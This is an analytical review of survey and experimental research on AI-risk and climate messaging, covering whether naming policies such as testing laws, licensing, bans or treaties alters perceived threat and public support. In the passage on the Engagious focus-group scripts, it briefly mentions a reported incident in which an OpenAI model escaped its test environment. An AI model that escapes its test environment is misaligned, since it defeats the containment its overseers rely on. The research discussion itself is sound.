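In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether political messages about AI and automation make people more willing to act. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read either nothing or one of three statements attributed to a fictitious politician.

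In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised policies to protect workers. In the optimistic one, he predicted new jobs and higher productivity and promised to promote the technology. In the balanced one, he called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Because every statement included a promise, the experiment can't show what a solution adds to a warning. It also dealt with jobs rather than catastrophe, and it didn't measure fatalism.

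Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, gave reasons, and said whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the statements. In the control group, 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign. The table shows how much each statement changed these percentages, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want intervention | Mention job losses | Willing to sign any petition |
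|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

Concern about jobs and demand for intervention moved together, but willingness to sign did not change with them. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to a threat-plus-solution message, raised demand for intervention the most but did not detectably increase willingness to sign. Judging by the published *p*-values, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 3.5 points or more.

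Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but they found a significant fall only for the balanced and optimistic statements. People may have seen less need for a petition once a politician had promised to act, but the pessimistic statement also contained a promise, so a promise alone probably doesn't explain the fall.

Tiredness may also explain the result. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and about four in ten made at least one mistake. The control group had no such test. If the extra work made people less willing to sign, it would have lowered the figures for all three statements and could have hidden a small increase from the pessimistic one.

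The change in opinion didn't last. When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later, the researchers found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention (*p* = 0.80).

### From saying yes to doing it

Across all groups, almost 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent signed one, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said yes. Signing meant going to another website, and the researchers had to put the link on the last page of the survey because the polling company would not allow it earlier. The changes in willingness in the table are therefore changes in what people said they would do, and most who said they would sign did not.

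Battiston and colleagues can't match the signatures to the statements people read, so they don't know whether any statement led to more signatures. They can count how many people in each group clicked on the link, which takes at least a little effort. Feldman and Hart had a similar problem. About 21 percent of their participants asked for the link to the EPA's comment page, but for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't see who used it.

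Even with traceable signatures, studying rare actions requires very large experiments. Detecting a rise in signing from 3 to 4 percent with 80 percent power would take about 5,300 people per arm. Detecting a doubling to 6 percent would take only about 750 per arm, but few one-page messages have that large an effect. Making the action easier would help. For instance, the survey could include a short letter to a legislator with a button to send it. More people would then act, and the researcher would know which text each of them had read.

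Another approach is to give every participant a choice about real money. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered a trial in which participants decide whether to keep a cash bonus or use it to reduce carbon emissions. They can act without leaving the survey, but must give up money to do so. An AI experiment could offer a choice between keeping a bonus and giving it to a group that campaigns for a testing law.

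The climate trial is also relevant to fatalism. Bilén and colleagues planned to recruit 10,000 Americans and give some of them scientific projections of climate damage, and others the same projections along with forecasts of economic and population growth. The forecasts may correct the belief that climate change will leave the world poorer than it is today, though they are not a solution. The planned questions cover hope and anxiety, whether people expect a richer or poorer world, and support for moderate policies and drastic ones, such as bans on fossil fuels.

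The researchers predicted that both sets of information would raise support for moderate policies, but that adding the growth forecasts would lower support for drastic ones. They scheduled the messages for November and December 2025 and the trial's end for January 2027. The October 2025 registry entry contains no results, and it is unclear whether any have appeared since.

If their prediction is correct, making people less gloomy would also reduce support for drastic measures, as the Oxford results on the pause suggested.

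## Whether a solution makes the threat seem smaller

A message that makes readers less gloomy may also make them less worried. Adding a policy solution to an AI warning could change how large the threat seems in at least three ways, one of which would make it seem larger.

| Mechanism | Perceived threat after adding a solution | Readers most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance effect | Falls, because the problem looks handled | People who expect the solution to be adopted and to work |
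| Solution aversion | Falls, because doubting the problem is easier than accepting the policy | People who dislike the policy |
| Less defensive disbelief | Rises, because a warning with a way out is easier to accept | People who strongly believe the world is fair |

If a survey asks only how likely an AI catastrophe is, reassured and averse readers will both give a lower number. Also asking how likely a catastrophe is if governments pass no new laws helps tell the two groups apart. Reassured readers should answer that question as they did before, because they still think the danger is real without the law, while averse readers should lower both answers, because they have come to doubt the danger itself.

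### Carbon removal and the worry about complacency

Climate researchers have studied the reassurance effect the most, because some scientists fear that talk of technical fixes will weaken support for cutting emissions. They call this *moral hazard*, a term from insurance for the carelessness of people who know they are covered.

Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, gave 984 American adults information about different ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Learning about certain kinds of removal lowered the perceived threat of climate change, which indirectly lowered support for policies to cut emissions. These results better supported the prediction that readers would expect the technology to solve the problem than the prediction that they would conclude climate change must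 be serious if scientists are considering such measures.

The information reduced perceived threat, but the evidence that this reduction indirectly affected policy support has the same weakness as Roniger's mediation analysis. Total support may not have changed.

The University of Michigan's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support* describes two more experiments that the same team ran later. One used a two-by-two design to vary information about carbon removal and about the impacts of climate change, such as heat waves and flooding. The results were mixed, and the university's headline gives much less cause for concern about carbon removal than the 2017 paper did.

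Most experiments on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, have found that learning about it reassures people little or not at all. In April 2024, researchers surveyed 2,509 Americans, who all first read how carbon emissions warm the planet. Some then read about cutting emissions, some read a balanced description of spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, some read both, and a control group read nothing more. Support for emissions policies was 0.05 standard deviations higher among people who read both than in the control group (*p* = 0.099). The 95 percent confidence interval is about −0.01 to 0.12, so the two texts together are very unlikely to have lowered support by a meaningful amount.

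People did take in the information. About 70 percent of those who read about the particles later recognised the technique as one that some experts consider promising, compared with about 20 percent of the others. On average, the description made people more concerned about global warming, except when it came with the text about cutting emissions. It also made them less confident that technology would solve the problem without emissions cuts. Readers may reasonably think the situation is bad if scientists are considering spraying acid into the sky.

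Experiments that measured people's actions had similar results. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) found that information about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on donations to climate charities or clicks on petition links among 2,284 Americans. A Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people also found little effect in either direction, except with extreme messengers and framings.

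The wording used to describe a solution may explain why some studies found reassurance and others did not. In 2019, Raimi and colleagues found that Americans became less supportive of cutting emissions after reading a highly optimistic description of solar geoengineering that suggested "we wouldn't have to do much more." A more moderate description in the same study had no such effect.

### Good news about AI compared with a law that doesn't exist yet

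The closest evidence on AI comes from the experiment in which Brodeur and colleagues compared scientists and journalists as messengers. They were mainly interested in what the messages said about AI and the environment. Some of the 2,142 participants read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by 40 percent if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that AI could come to use as much electricity as a whole country. A control group read neither text.

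The table shows how far each message moved average answers from those of the control group, on scales from −100 to 100.

| Question | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
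| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |

The paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages, which overstates the results. The combined effect of the two positive messages was not significant at the 5 percent level (one-sided *p* = 0.069). Only the version that cited a news article had a significant effect, lowering support by 6.0 points (*p* = 0.034). The control group averaged about 42, so people who read the positive messages still favoured regulation by a wide margin.

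The last row suggests that reassurance on one topic may not make people more optimistic about AI overall. Bad news about electricity made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, but good news about buildings did not make them more optimistic. Brodeur and colleagues point out that differences between the texts may explain this, since the good news was about building technology and the bad news was about AI more broadly.

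No group in this experiment read a warning followed by good news. The good news was also about AI itself rather than a policy, and that difference affects what a reader should conclude. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent without a testing law and 5 percent with one. She thinks the law has a 40 percent chance of passing. Her overall estimate is:

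0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14 percent

An article then convinces her that the law has a 60 percent chance of passing, and her estimate of the risk falls to 11 percent. She is less worried, and her reasoning is sound. But she still thinks the law would reduce the risk by 15 points, so she has as much reason to support it as before.

Now suppose she instead reads that engineers have made great progress in controlling powerful systems, and she lowers her estimate of the risk without a law from 20 to 8 percent. If she still puts the risk with a law at 5 percent, the law would reduce it by only 3 percentage points, so this kind of reassurance does weaken the case for regulation.

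In most of the climate experiments, researchers told people about a technology and then measured support for a different response, cutting emissions. These experiments are therefore better evidence about whether praising technical safety work reduces support for a testing law than about whether proposing the law does. They also raise the possibility that proposing one policy reduces support for another. A reader satisfied with a testing law might see less need for a treaty, and a researcher who asked only about the testing law would miss this.

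### Temperature forecasts with a carbon tax attached

Campbell and Kay coined the term "solution aversion" in *Solution Aversion* (2014). Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes their climate experiment. Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century and then evaluated a proposed policy. Some evaluated a carbon tax or other regulation, while others evaluated a policy that relied on the free market, for example through new green technology.

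Only 22 percent of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was regulation, compared with 55 percent when it relied on the market. The policy made no difference among Democrats.

A 33-point gap is very large for a change that doesn't affect how much the planet will warm, but Campbell and Kay's experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. If this one had 120, divided equally by party and policy, each percentage comes from about 30 Republicans. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is then roughly 10 to 56 points, so the true effect could be less than a third of the published one. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

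The experiment also compared the two policies only with each other, not with a forecast that proposed no policy. If 55 percent of Republicans would have believed the forecast by itself, proposing regulation lowered belief by 33 percentage points and proposing a market solution had no effect. If only 22 percent would have believed it, regulation had no effect and the market solution raised belief by 33 points. A campaigner deciding whether to end an AI warning with a testing law needs to know which is closer to the truth.

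Distrust of the source, rather than a wish to avoid the policy, could also explain the Republicans' answers. Someone who sees a temperature forecast next to a carbon tax may infer that the writer has an agenda and exaggerated the forecast to suit it. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a conservative messenger might overcome the distrust without any change to the tax.

Solution aversion occurs among liberals too. In an experiment on violent home break-ins, Campbell and Kay found that people with liberal views on guns were more likely to play down how common break-ins are when the proposed solution was looser gun laws instead of tighter ones.

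Feldman and Hart's tentative finding that conservatives became more afraid of climate change after reading about a federal pollution limit points the other way.

### Geoengineering as a policy that sceptics might like

A much larger experiment tested a related idea and included a group that read about no climate policy. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues recruited about 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England for *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, a working paper that became *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015). Everyone read the same article, supposedly from a science journal. It warned that carbon dioxide stays in the air longer than scientists had thought and that proposed emissions limits would not prevent flooded coasts and widespread drought.

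Each participant read one of three news stories before the scientific article. In the first, scientists responded to the findings by demanding even stricter emissions limits. In the second, the scientists wanted more investment in geoengineering, which they considered more effective than stricter limits. The third was about developers who had to pay for traffic lights. Participants then rated how convincing the scientific article was and how much risk they saw in climate change.

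Kahan and colleagues expected people's values to determine how they reacted. People who prize commerce and respect social hierarchy tend to be sceptical about climate change, because accepting the danger would justify restrictions on business. People who value equality and community tend to believe in the danger more readily, since they already see business as a source of injustice. According to this theory, which Kahan calls *cultural cognition*, people also have a social reason to agree with their own group, because they can lose friends by holding the wrong opinion, while one person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate.

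The geoengineering story made people with opposing values disagree less about the scientific article. It also left readers slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, which is evidence against the reassurance effect. Disagreement could have fallen because sceptics became more convinced or because believers became less convinced, but the higher average concern makes it unlikely that believers' doubts were the whole explanation.

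Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* objects that the geoengineering story did not reflect mainstream scientific opinion. The objection has some force, because the scientists in the story presented geoengineering as a better alternative to stricter limits, while experts generally see it as an addition to emissions cuts. This doesn't undermine the finding that the story changed readers' opinions, but an honest communicator could not use the same story. It would also be dishonest to win over AI sceptics by promising that competition between companies would make AI safe, if the communicator didn't believe it.

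Raising belief in the danger may also do little to increase support for the policy a campaigner wants. A Republican who accepts the temperature forecast because it comes with green technology may still oppose a carbon tax, and may feel that the technology makes the tax unnecessary.

### Warnings that readers refuse to believe

Including a solution may make people take the threat less seriously, but in some circumstances leaving it out could do so instead. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, start from the idea that many people need to believe the world is just, orderly and stable. Climate change threatens that belief because it will harm people who did nothing to cause it, such as children. One way to keep the belief is to deny that the planet is warming.

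Feinberg and Willer compared global warming articles that ended with possible solutions to ones that did not. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) summarises their finding that, among people with a strong belief in a just world, alarming messages reduced scepticism about climate change when they included solutions and increased it when they did not. People with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern.

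The second experiment manipulated the belief itself. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, the researchers disguised the manipulation as a word puzzle for 45 people recruited online. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail," and the rest unscrambled ones such as "Often, justice will not prevail." The researchers then measured the participants' scepticism about climate change.

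With about 22 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 0.83 standard deviations or more, seven times the effect that the article on AI's dangers had on support for regulation. A small study that finds a significant effect will usually exaggerate it, because only a large estimate can reach significance. Willer and colleagues, who include both of the original researchers, call the 2011 studies underpowered and propose a set of replications with 6,860 people in total. Their 2021 summary describes the plan but gives no results. Voelkel, another member of that team, later replicated tests of highly cited climate messages and found weak results, which is another reason for caution.

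Willer and colleagues also describe the messages without solutions as "unsolvable." An article that leads readers to think nothing can be done is more hopeless than one that only describes a danger, as the invented AI warning does without the testing law. Even a successful replication might therefore overstate the harm of leaving the law out.

Average perceived threat rose in the Oxford and Zurich experiments on AI, so denial can't have been widespread, but a minority of readers may still have come to see the threat as smaller. To look for them, a researcher could measure belief in a just world a week before people read the warning, so that neither the warning nor a word puzzle affects their answers.

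### When a solution has opposing effects

A solution can make the threat look smaller and still raise support for a policy. Take an invented example in which a testing law lowers perceived threat by 0.3 points and raises response efficacy by 0.4 points, both on seven-point scales. Each point of perceived threat is worth 0.2 points of support for the law, and each point of response efficacy is worth 0.3. The net effect is:

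(−0.3 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.3) = −0.06 + 0.12 = +0.06

The table shows how much each of these numbers would have to change, with the other three held constant, to make the net effect negative.

| Quantity | In the example | Net effect is negative if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in perceived threat | 0.3 | More than 0.6 |
| Rise in response efficacy | 0.4 | Less than 0.2 |
| Support gained per point of threat | 0.2 | More than 0.4 |
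| Support gained per point of response efficacy | 0.3 | Less than 0.15 |

The rise in response efficacy is the figure most likely to be smaller than expected. If it is 0.09 points, as in Hart and Feldman's climate experiment, the total is −0.06 + 0.027, or about −0.03.

The effect of perceived threat on support probably depends on the policy, and the Oxford results suggest that it is larger for a pause. If each point of perceived threat added 0.5 points of support for a pause, the same message would lower that support by 0.03 points while raising support for the testing law by 0.06.

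Readers also differ. Suppose some dislike federal regulation, and the law lowers their perceived threat by 0.3 points and their response efficacy by 0.1, so their support falls by 0.09. If these readers make up 30 percent of the audience and everyone else reacts as in the original example, the average gain in support shrinks to 0.015. At 40 percent, there is no average gain.

Adding the two effects together is a simplification, because in Witte's model a remedy matters more to frightened people. Each additional point of response efficacy might raise support by 0.4 points in a frightened reader and 0.2 in a calm one. With the other numbers unchanged, the frightened reader's support would then rise by 0.10 points and the calm reader's by 0.02.

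Opposing effects are also easy to miss in an experiment. If answers to each question have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, an experiment needs about 570 people per arm to detect the fall in perceived threat and about 320 to detect the rise in response efficacy. It would need about 14,000 per arm to detect the net change in support of 0.06 points. An experiment with 600 people per arm would probably find that the testing law changed both beliefs but had no detectable effect on support. The researcher should report all three results, because reporting only the result for support would leave out the changes in belief.

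### Wording that says the policy is missing

Here are two invented endings for the AI warning:

> Government scientists and AI companies are already testing powerful systems for dangerous abilities.

> No federal law requires companies to test powerful systems for dangerous abilities. Congress could pass one.

The two endings can both be true. The first encourages readers to think that someone is handling the problem, much as the most optimistic description of solar geoengineering did. The second should reassure them less, although nobody seems to have compared endings like these in an experiment on AI catastrophe.

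A campaigner can also weaken the second ending by overselling the law. Writing that a testing law "would make AI safe" might raise response efficacy, but readers could conclude that a danger one law can remove is minor. Writing that the law "would catch some dangerous systems before release" is a more modest claim and easier to defend.

Changing the wording in this way does nothing about solution aversion, because a reader who dislikes the law will dislike it just as much when it is missing. Which readers react this way depends on the policy. Someone who distrusts federal agencies may find the danger harder to believe when the remedy is licensing, and someone who thinks treaties restrict only the countries that obey them may react the same way to a treaty. People on the left could also find the danger harder to believe, for instance if the proposed solution were to give AI companies public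 money and let them regulate themselves.

These are guesses, and the party divisions over climate change may be a poor guide to AI. Most Republicans already support stricter AI regulation, so fewer of them have a reason to deny the problem to avoid the policy. Kahan's theory suggests that this could change if people come to see concern about AI as a sign of belonging to one party. Always pairing warnings with one party's favourite policy might contribute to that, even if each message persuades its readers.

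Disbelief can also come from distrust of the messenger, as it may have for the conservatives in the Engagious groups. To separate this distrust from dislike of a policy, a researcher could ask people how much they like licensing, testing, compute limits and a treaty. A week later, she would give everyone the same warning from the same writer, with one of the four policies or none attached at random. Solution aversion predicts that people who receive a policy they had said they disliked will perceive less threat than people with the same opinions who receive no policy.

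## Which solution the message names

Licensing, safety testing, compute limits, a treaty and a ban would probably have different effects at the end of the same AI warning, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares them. Most of the evidence is about how popular each policy is, which is a poor guide to what it would do in a message. These invented figures for support for two policies show why:

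| Policy | No message | Threat only | Threat plus this policy | Gain from naming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | 72% | 76% | 78% | 2 points |
| Compute limit | 45% | 50% | 58% | 8 points |

Testing has more support in every column, but naming the compute limit has four times the effect, because fewer readers had heard of it. A campaigner who wants a law this year should probably name testing, because its 78 percent support counts for more in Congress than the compute limit's 58 percent.

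A policy's popularity also doesn't measure its effect on fatalism or perceived threat. Someone can favour a treaty and still feel more hopeless after reading about it, because it reminds her how unlikely governments are to agree.

### Support for the same ban at 63 and 21 percent

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports the institute's online survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, which has a margin of error of 4.2 points. The institute favours regulation, but it published the wording of every question in *AI Toplines* (2026), so readers can judge how it might have influenced the answers.

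| Policy, and how the survey posed the question | For | Against, or for the other option |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems (agree or disagree) | 86% | 6% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it (agree or disagree) | 82% | 8% |
| Required guardrails, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release (with arguments on both sides) | 71% | 13% |
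| Required government review before release, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Testing by government experts (with arguments on both sides) | 59% | 23% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries (with arguments on both sides) | 55% | 26% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or required guardrails | 21% | 66% |

Both questions described the ban in almost the same words. Building systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal "for the time being," until research proved them safe. Three times as many people chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation as when it was guardrails. These answers are consistent, because someone who prefers guardrails to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, would give both. The institute interprets the 63 percent more as a rejection of unregulated AI than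 as a call for prohibition, which seems right.

A warning that ends by proposing a ban and mentions no other policy puts its readers in much the same position as the first question did. They may support the ban until an opponent offers guardrails instead. An experiment that only asks about the ban straight after the message would not detect this loss of support, so the researcher should also ask people to choose between the ban and a milder law.

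The item with 82 percent agreement is also close to a ban, since it would stop companies from building AI systems "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them." But it sets a higher threshold than the ban, offers no alternative and avoids the word "illegal." People also tend to agree with statements in surveys, which inflates every agree-or-disagree result. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported majority support for a similar position. Its majority combined people who think expert-level AI should never be developed with people who would allow it once it has been shown to be controllable. The second group might accept a testing law and oppose a ban.

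Americans have become more willing to choose a ban over no regulation. In a January 2025 poll by the same institute, reported in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 48 percent preferred a ban and 18 percent preferred no regulation. By June 2026, support for a ban had risen 15 points while support for no regulation had hardly changed, so most of the gain matches a fall in the share who were unsure. The samples may not be fully comparable, since Transformer doesn't say that the first poll was limited to likely voters.

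### How much the objections mattered

The institute's headline result, 78 percent favoring guardrails over no regulation, came from a question without a counterargument, although the institute says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached." The guardrails option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, but no costs. Under the other option, users were responsible for anything illegal and AI companies had no new duties.

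Eight other questions did give arguments from supporters and opponents, and between 55 and 71 percent were still in favour. The opposing argument on the testing bill was that it would "slow innovation and give the government too much control over AI development." The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found something similar when it surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. They were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but bipartisan majorities still favoured five proposals before Congress.

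Objections seem to reduce the margin of support. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans want the White House to safety test AI* reports that supporters outnumbered opponents 20 to 1 in a YouGov poll of 1,000 people. When the AI Policy Institute asked about testing by government experts and included objections in the question, the ratio was about 2.6 to 1. The two questions may also have differed in other ways.

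The supporters' arguments named dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, so each of these questions contained a short warning. People who answered in the published order had also read about those dangers several times before they chose between guardrails and no regulation. The survey therefore measured support for policies among people who had just read a series of warnings, with no comparison group that had read none. The institute says it used split samples, in which different people see different versions of a question, for some topics, but the published results don't mark any policy question as answered by only part of the sample.

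### Testing, licensing and compute limits in the polls

The institute's eight questions on federal oversight describe different policies, though the institute treats them as different framings of one idea. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. The testing bill, which 71 percent supported, would make companies test their own systems. The least popular version, at 59 percent, described an existing arrangement in which government experts test models with the companies' cooperation.

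Who carries out the policy may also matter. Republicans supported testing by government experts more than Democrats did (65 percent to 56), perhaps because a Republican administration was doing the testing. In each party, 72 percent supported the bill in Congress. Writing in a warning that "Congress could require" a test might therefore divide readers less than crediting the White House, although the survey didn't vary this separately.

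Licensing appears to be about as popular as guardrails, at least when the question also describes the dangers that a licensing board would guard against. In the January 2025 poll, 73 percent chose safety standards combined with approval from a government board before deployment, and 7 percent chose no regulation. The June 2026 guardrails question included no such board and had a similar result, 78 to 8. In AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, respondents had four options, ranging from a pause to free development, and 80 percent chose an option with board approval.

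None of these polls asked about a compute limit. The closest question was about export controls on AI software and hardware, which 64 percent supported and 16 percent opposed. Those controls restrict who can buy American technology, not how much of it American companies can use. A compute limit set at the size of today's largest training runs would in practice be close to the ban on more powerful systems. Readers might react quite differently depending on whether the writer calls it a cap or a ban.

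### Which features of regulation people choose

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a *conjoint experiment* instead of asking about ready-made regulations. This method shows people pairs of proposals with several randomly varied features and records which they choose. The survey covered 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each participant compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

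| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | International | National |

For each version, the researchers calculated a *marginal mean*, the average probability that people choose a proposal with that version, whatever its other features:

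MM = E[*Y* | *X* = version]

The marginal mean is the share of proposals with a given version of a feature that people chose. It was 12 percentage points higher for safety than for innovation. For the other two features, the gaps were about 3 points, in favour of government authorities and international rules.

A gap of 12 points understates the preference slightly, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so it couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57 percent, let *p* be the share of people who chose the safety proposal:

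0.57 × (*p* − (1 − *p*)) = 0.12, so *p* ≈ 0.6

People therefore chose safety over innovation about 60 percent of the time when they had to pick one. By the same calculation, a three-point gap means they chose government over firms, or international over national rules, only about 53 percent of the time.

American participants preferred safety and government authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese participants preferred national rules, and their preference for safety was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). The effects of the features were roughly additive, so combining safety and international rules in one proposal had no noticeable effect beyond the sum of their separate effects.

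These results suggest that a writer should say what a proposed law would protect people from before explaining which body would run it. They don't show how well any named policy would do, because a testing law and a licensing law could have the same three features. They also can't show the effect of a warning, because every participant read a short introduction to the benefits and risks of AI in each area, and no group read about the risks alone.

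People who saw AI as a risk to society preferred safety more strongly, but their views on who should regulate AI, and at what level, were much like other people's. If a warning affects preferences in the same way, it would make readers want stricter rules without making them more supportive of a treaty.

However, the order of the three topics, which was random, affected both of those views. The preference for government authority was about four points stronger on the second topic than on the first, and the preference for international rules was about three points stronger on the third than on the first. By the later topics, participants had read more about both AI's risks and its benefits, and had practised the task. An experiment with a threat-only message before the choices would help settle the question.

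### The claim that "standards" beats "ban"

Safe to Say, which supplies talking points to people who campaign on AI, tells them that replacing the word "ban" with "standards" changed support by 9 to 20 points in a study of 60,000 people. The study exists, but it was about climate policy and didn't test that change in wording.

The service's methodology page, *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how*, attributes the evidence to the Potential Energy Coalition, a climate marketing group. The coalition and its partners surveyed 57,968 people in 23 countries between June and August 2023, according to the Institute for Public Relations, and tested several framings of many policies. Shetty (2024), in *Love For Future Generations Motivates People to Support Climate Action*, quotes their report's finding that framings with the words "mandate," "ban" or "phaseout" had nine points less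 support on average than framings without them, and up to 20 points less in some cases.

The nine points are therefore an average difference between two groups of framings, and the 20 points are an extreme. Several ideas did well, including "standards," upgrading and reducing dependency.

Yoder reports in *Most People Globally Support ‘Whatever It Takes’ to Limit Climate Change* that 54 percent supported "banning" gas appliances in buildings, while 74 percent supported requiring "better technologies" and "smart upgrades" in all new construction. The second policy sounds nicer, but it also requires less of people, because it applies only to new construction and doesn't mention gas. Someone with a gas cooker could easily oppose the first policy and support the second on the merits.

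To test the word itself, a researcher would have to keep the law the same. Here are two invented endings for an AI warning:

> Congress could ban companies from releasing powerful AI systems that fail a safety test.

> Congress could set a safety standard that powerful AI systems must meet before companies release them.

Both sentences describe nearly the same law. If the second won by nine points, campaigners would have good reason to use it. The gap between guardrails and a ban in the June 2026 poll is not evidence of such a wording effect, because guardrails would let companies build systems that the ban would forbid.

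A softer word may also weaken the warning. A reader who sees "standard" may infer that the danger is ordinary, like faulty wiring, while "ban" could suggest that the writer takes the talk of catastrophe seriously. The researcher should therefore measure both perceived threat and support for the law after each ending.

### Six policies at the end of one script

Engagious tested scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. The script it recommends starts with harms that people already see, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then describes the OpenAI model's escape from its test environment, known as the Hugging Face incident. After that come future catastrophes, in which people use AI to cause mass harm or seize control, or AI itself becomes the threat. It ends with six policies:

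- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies must report worrying incidents.
- Companies must have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States strengthens its export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centres.

In the July round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that support for the policies doesn't depend on fear of extinction, which is plausible because most of them also address smaller problems. A person may want a say over data centres because of her electricity bill, for example, so her support is weak evidence that she believed the warning.

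Since participants heard the six policies together, the summary can't show how much each contributed. Engagious also chose the script's order in advance and reports no test of another order, so people might have reacted just as well to a script that began with catastrophe.

Conservatives responded better to the specific policies than to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. They can see what the government would do under a law that requires a kill switch, but would have to imagine what "more regulation" involves. Liberals accepted the specific policies too, but some expected companies to flout the rules or government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Another sentence on who checks the companies and what penalties they face might address her doubt about response efficacy.

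The new script replaced the July script's warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with a passage on the Hugging Face incident, which Engagious credits with a sizable persuasive effect. Engagious may well be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the incident's effect, because the participants and other parts of the script also changed. An argument that AI is dehumanising replaced one that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly. The new script also included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive.

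Engagious could have isolated the incident's effect by randomly assigning groups in the same week to hear either the executives' warnings or a description of the incident, with the rest of the script unchanged. That test would still show only how to make a threat credible, not which solution to attach to it.

Engagious doesn't name a client or give the number of participants. It compared the safety message with what it calls a "techno-optimistic" opposition script, so the client probably wanted regulation. The summary contains no dial scores, so readers can't check how large any of the differences were.

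### Treaties and the worry about China

Two small American experiments tested exercises meant to raise support for international cooperation on AI. In the first, 39 people considered whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until most concluded they would trust nobody. In the second, 40 people imagined being president and deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough there. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation.

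With two equal arms of about 20 people, such an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Average agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI was already above 6 on a seven-point scale, which left little room for a rise. Most people would probably say the same about any powerful technology. Agreement that a joint project would be better than a race also averaged between 5.6 and 6.1, but the statement didn't mention what a country might have to give up.

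Support for international cooperation is much lower when a question mentions competition with China. In the June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 55 percent supported shared international safety standards after reading opponents' warning that progress could slow "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions," including 49 percent of Republicans and 55 percent of Democrats. The parties were much further apart on a differently worded question in a May 2026 poll, described in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026). Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

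Neither question described a treaty that would bind China. In the institute's question, the supporters' argument was about coordinating with allies, which doesn't answer the objection about adversaries. A treaty with inspections that China had signed would answer it. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men worried that China would carry on if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, and their worry about China was a reason to want one.

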